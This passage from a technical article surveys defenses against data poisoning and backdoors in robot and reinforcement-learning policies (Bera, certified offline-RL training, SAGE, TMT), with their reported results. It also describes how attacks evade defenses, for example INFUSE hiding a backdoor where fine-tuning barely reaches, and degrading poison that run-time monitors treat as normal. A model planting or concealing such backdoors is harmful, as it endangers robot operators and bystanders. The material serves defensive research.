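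*When Attention Betrays*, from February 2026, introduced a related method called Bera. It finds image regions that attract unusual attention deep in the network and differ from a clean reference, masks them, and reconstructs the image with a decoder. On OpenVLA, with 30 trials for each of four grasping and interaction tasks, the attack's success rate fell from 90–97% to 3–7%. Task success without a trigger fell by at most one trial in 30. Preventing the attacker's action did not always restore the correct one, though. On a second model, DexGraspVLA, the robot acted correctly in 67–83% of triggered trials after repair.

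Bera builds its clean reference from successful episodes, so it also depends on a kind of trusted set. A red bottle cap, which fits into a scene with a drink can, was harder to remove than a checkerboard. The main tests used a poisoning rate of 30%, while a contributor with ten episodes among 10,000 could reach at most 0.1%.

Run-time defenses can catch a backdoor that came with a downloaded model, which no score on the team's own dataset can find. The INFUSE attack, for example, hides its backdoor in parts of the model that later fine-tuning barely changes. But run-time defenses learn what is normal from the policy they protect. If degrading poison makes the gripper open too early in every run, the defense treats early opening as normal and doesn't flag it. A curation score is more likely to catch this kind of poison, and it can find the responsible episodes before the robot moves.

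### Training with a guarantee

A certified defense limits how much damage any poison up to a given size can do, whatever it looks like. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed one for policies that learn from recorded runs with rewards. Their method adds noise during training so that no small group of runs can change the result much, a technique called differential privacy. If J is the expected return after training on clean data, the return J′ after poisoning satisfies

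J′ ≥ e^(−ε) (J − bδ)

Here b is the highest possible return, and ε and δ measure how much the poisoned runs can affect training. If δ is negligible, the policy keeps at least half of its return when ε is below ln 2, or about 0.69. ε increases with the amount of poison and decreases with the amount of noise.

In the Atari game Freeway, this guarantee held with up to 7.17% of the recorded runs poisoned (about 70 of 976). In Breakout, it held with up to 2.05% poisoned (about 75 of 3,648). An earlier method, COPA, tolerated 0.008% in Freeway and 0.0075% in Breakout. Those shares are less than one run in datasets of this size, and COPA could certify only shortened games, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

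The noise lowers ordinary performance. In Freeway, the average score fell from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9, depending on the noise level. In Breakout, one learning algorithm's score fell from 389 to 103 at the highest noise level. The experiments covered only games and one simulated running task, and the noise would probably do more harm on robot datasets with a few hundred episodes.

A guarantee about average return also does little to rule out a dormant backdoor. If the trigger appears in one run out of 1,000, J can barely change even if the robot fails on every such run. Liu and colleagues offer a second, more relevant guarantee, which gives the number of training runs an attacker could alter without changing the action chosen for a given observation. In principle, a robot that sees a red sticker could compute this number and refuse to act if it is small. In Breakout, with the least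 noise, the number averaged between three and four. This guarantee requires a short list of possible actions, so it doesn't directly apply to an arm with continuous commands.

### After the first confirmed poison

Once the team has traced an incident and confirmed a poisoned episode, it knows what to look for. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use such examples to find the rest. They collect a small verified set, label each example g = 1 if it is poisoned and g = 0 if it is clean, and score every other example by a weighted average of these labels:

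score = Σ exp(τ·sim) g / Σ exp(τ·sim)

Here sim is the cosine similarity to a verified example, and τ controls how much more weight the closest examples get. Suppose τ = 10, and an episode has a similarity of 0.9 to one verified poisoned episode and 0.7 to each of two verified clean episodes. Its score is e⁹/(e⁹ + 2e⁷), or 0.79. If the verified set contained only clean examples, every score would be 0.

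On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images for each of three attacks that need no trigger, and discarded less than 2% of the data. So about half or more of the discarded images were poisoned, compared with 1.8% in the example above. One competing method stopped more backdoor attacks than SAGE, but it discarded so much data that the model's accuracy fell below 50%. Han and colleagues also found that the spread of verified clean examples across classes mattered more than their number. For a robot dataset, that suggests checking a few episodes of every task instead of many episodes of one.

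A team that knows the trigger can also repair the policy. In a preliminary test, *TMT* trains a copy of the backdoored policy to act in scenes with the trigger as the original does in the same scenes without it. Across the three attacks, success in triggered runs rose from less than 1% to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and success in normal runs changed by at most 2.2 points. However, the next policy trained on the dataset could learn the backdoor too unless the team removes the poisoned episodes.
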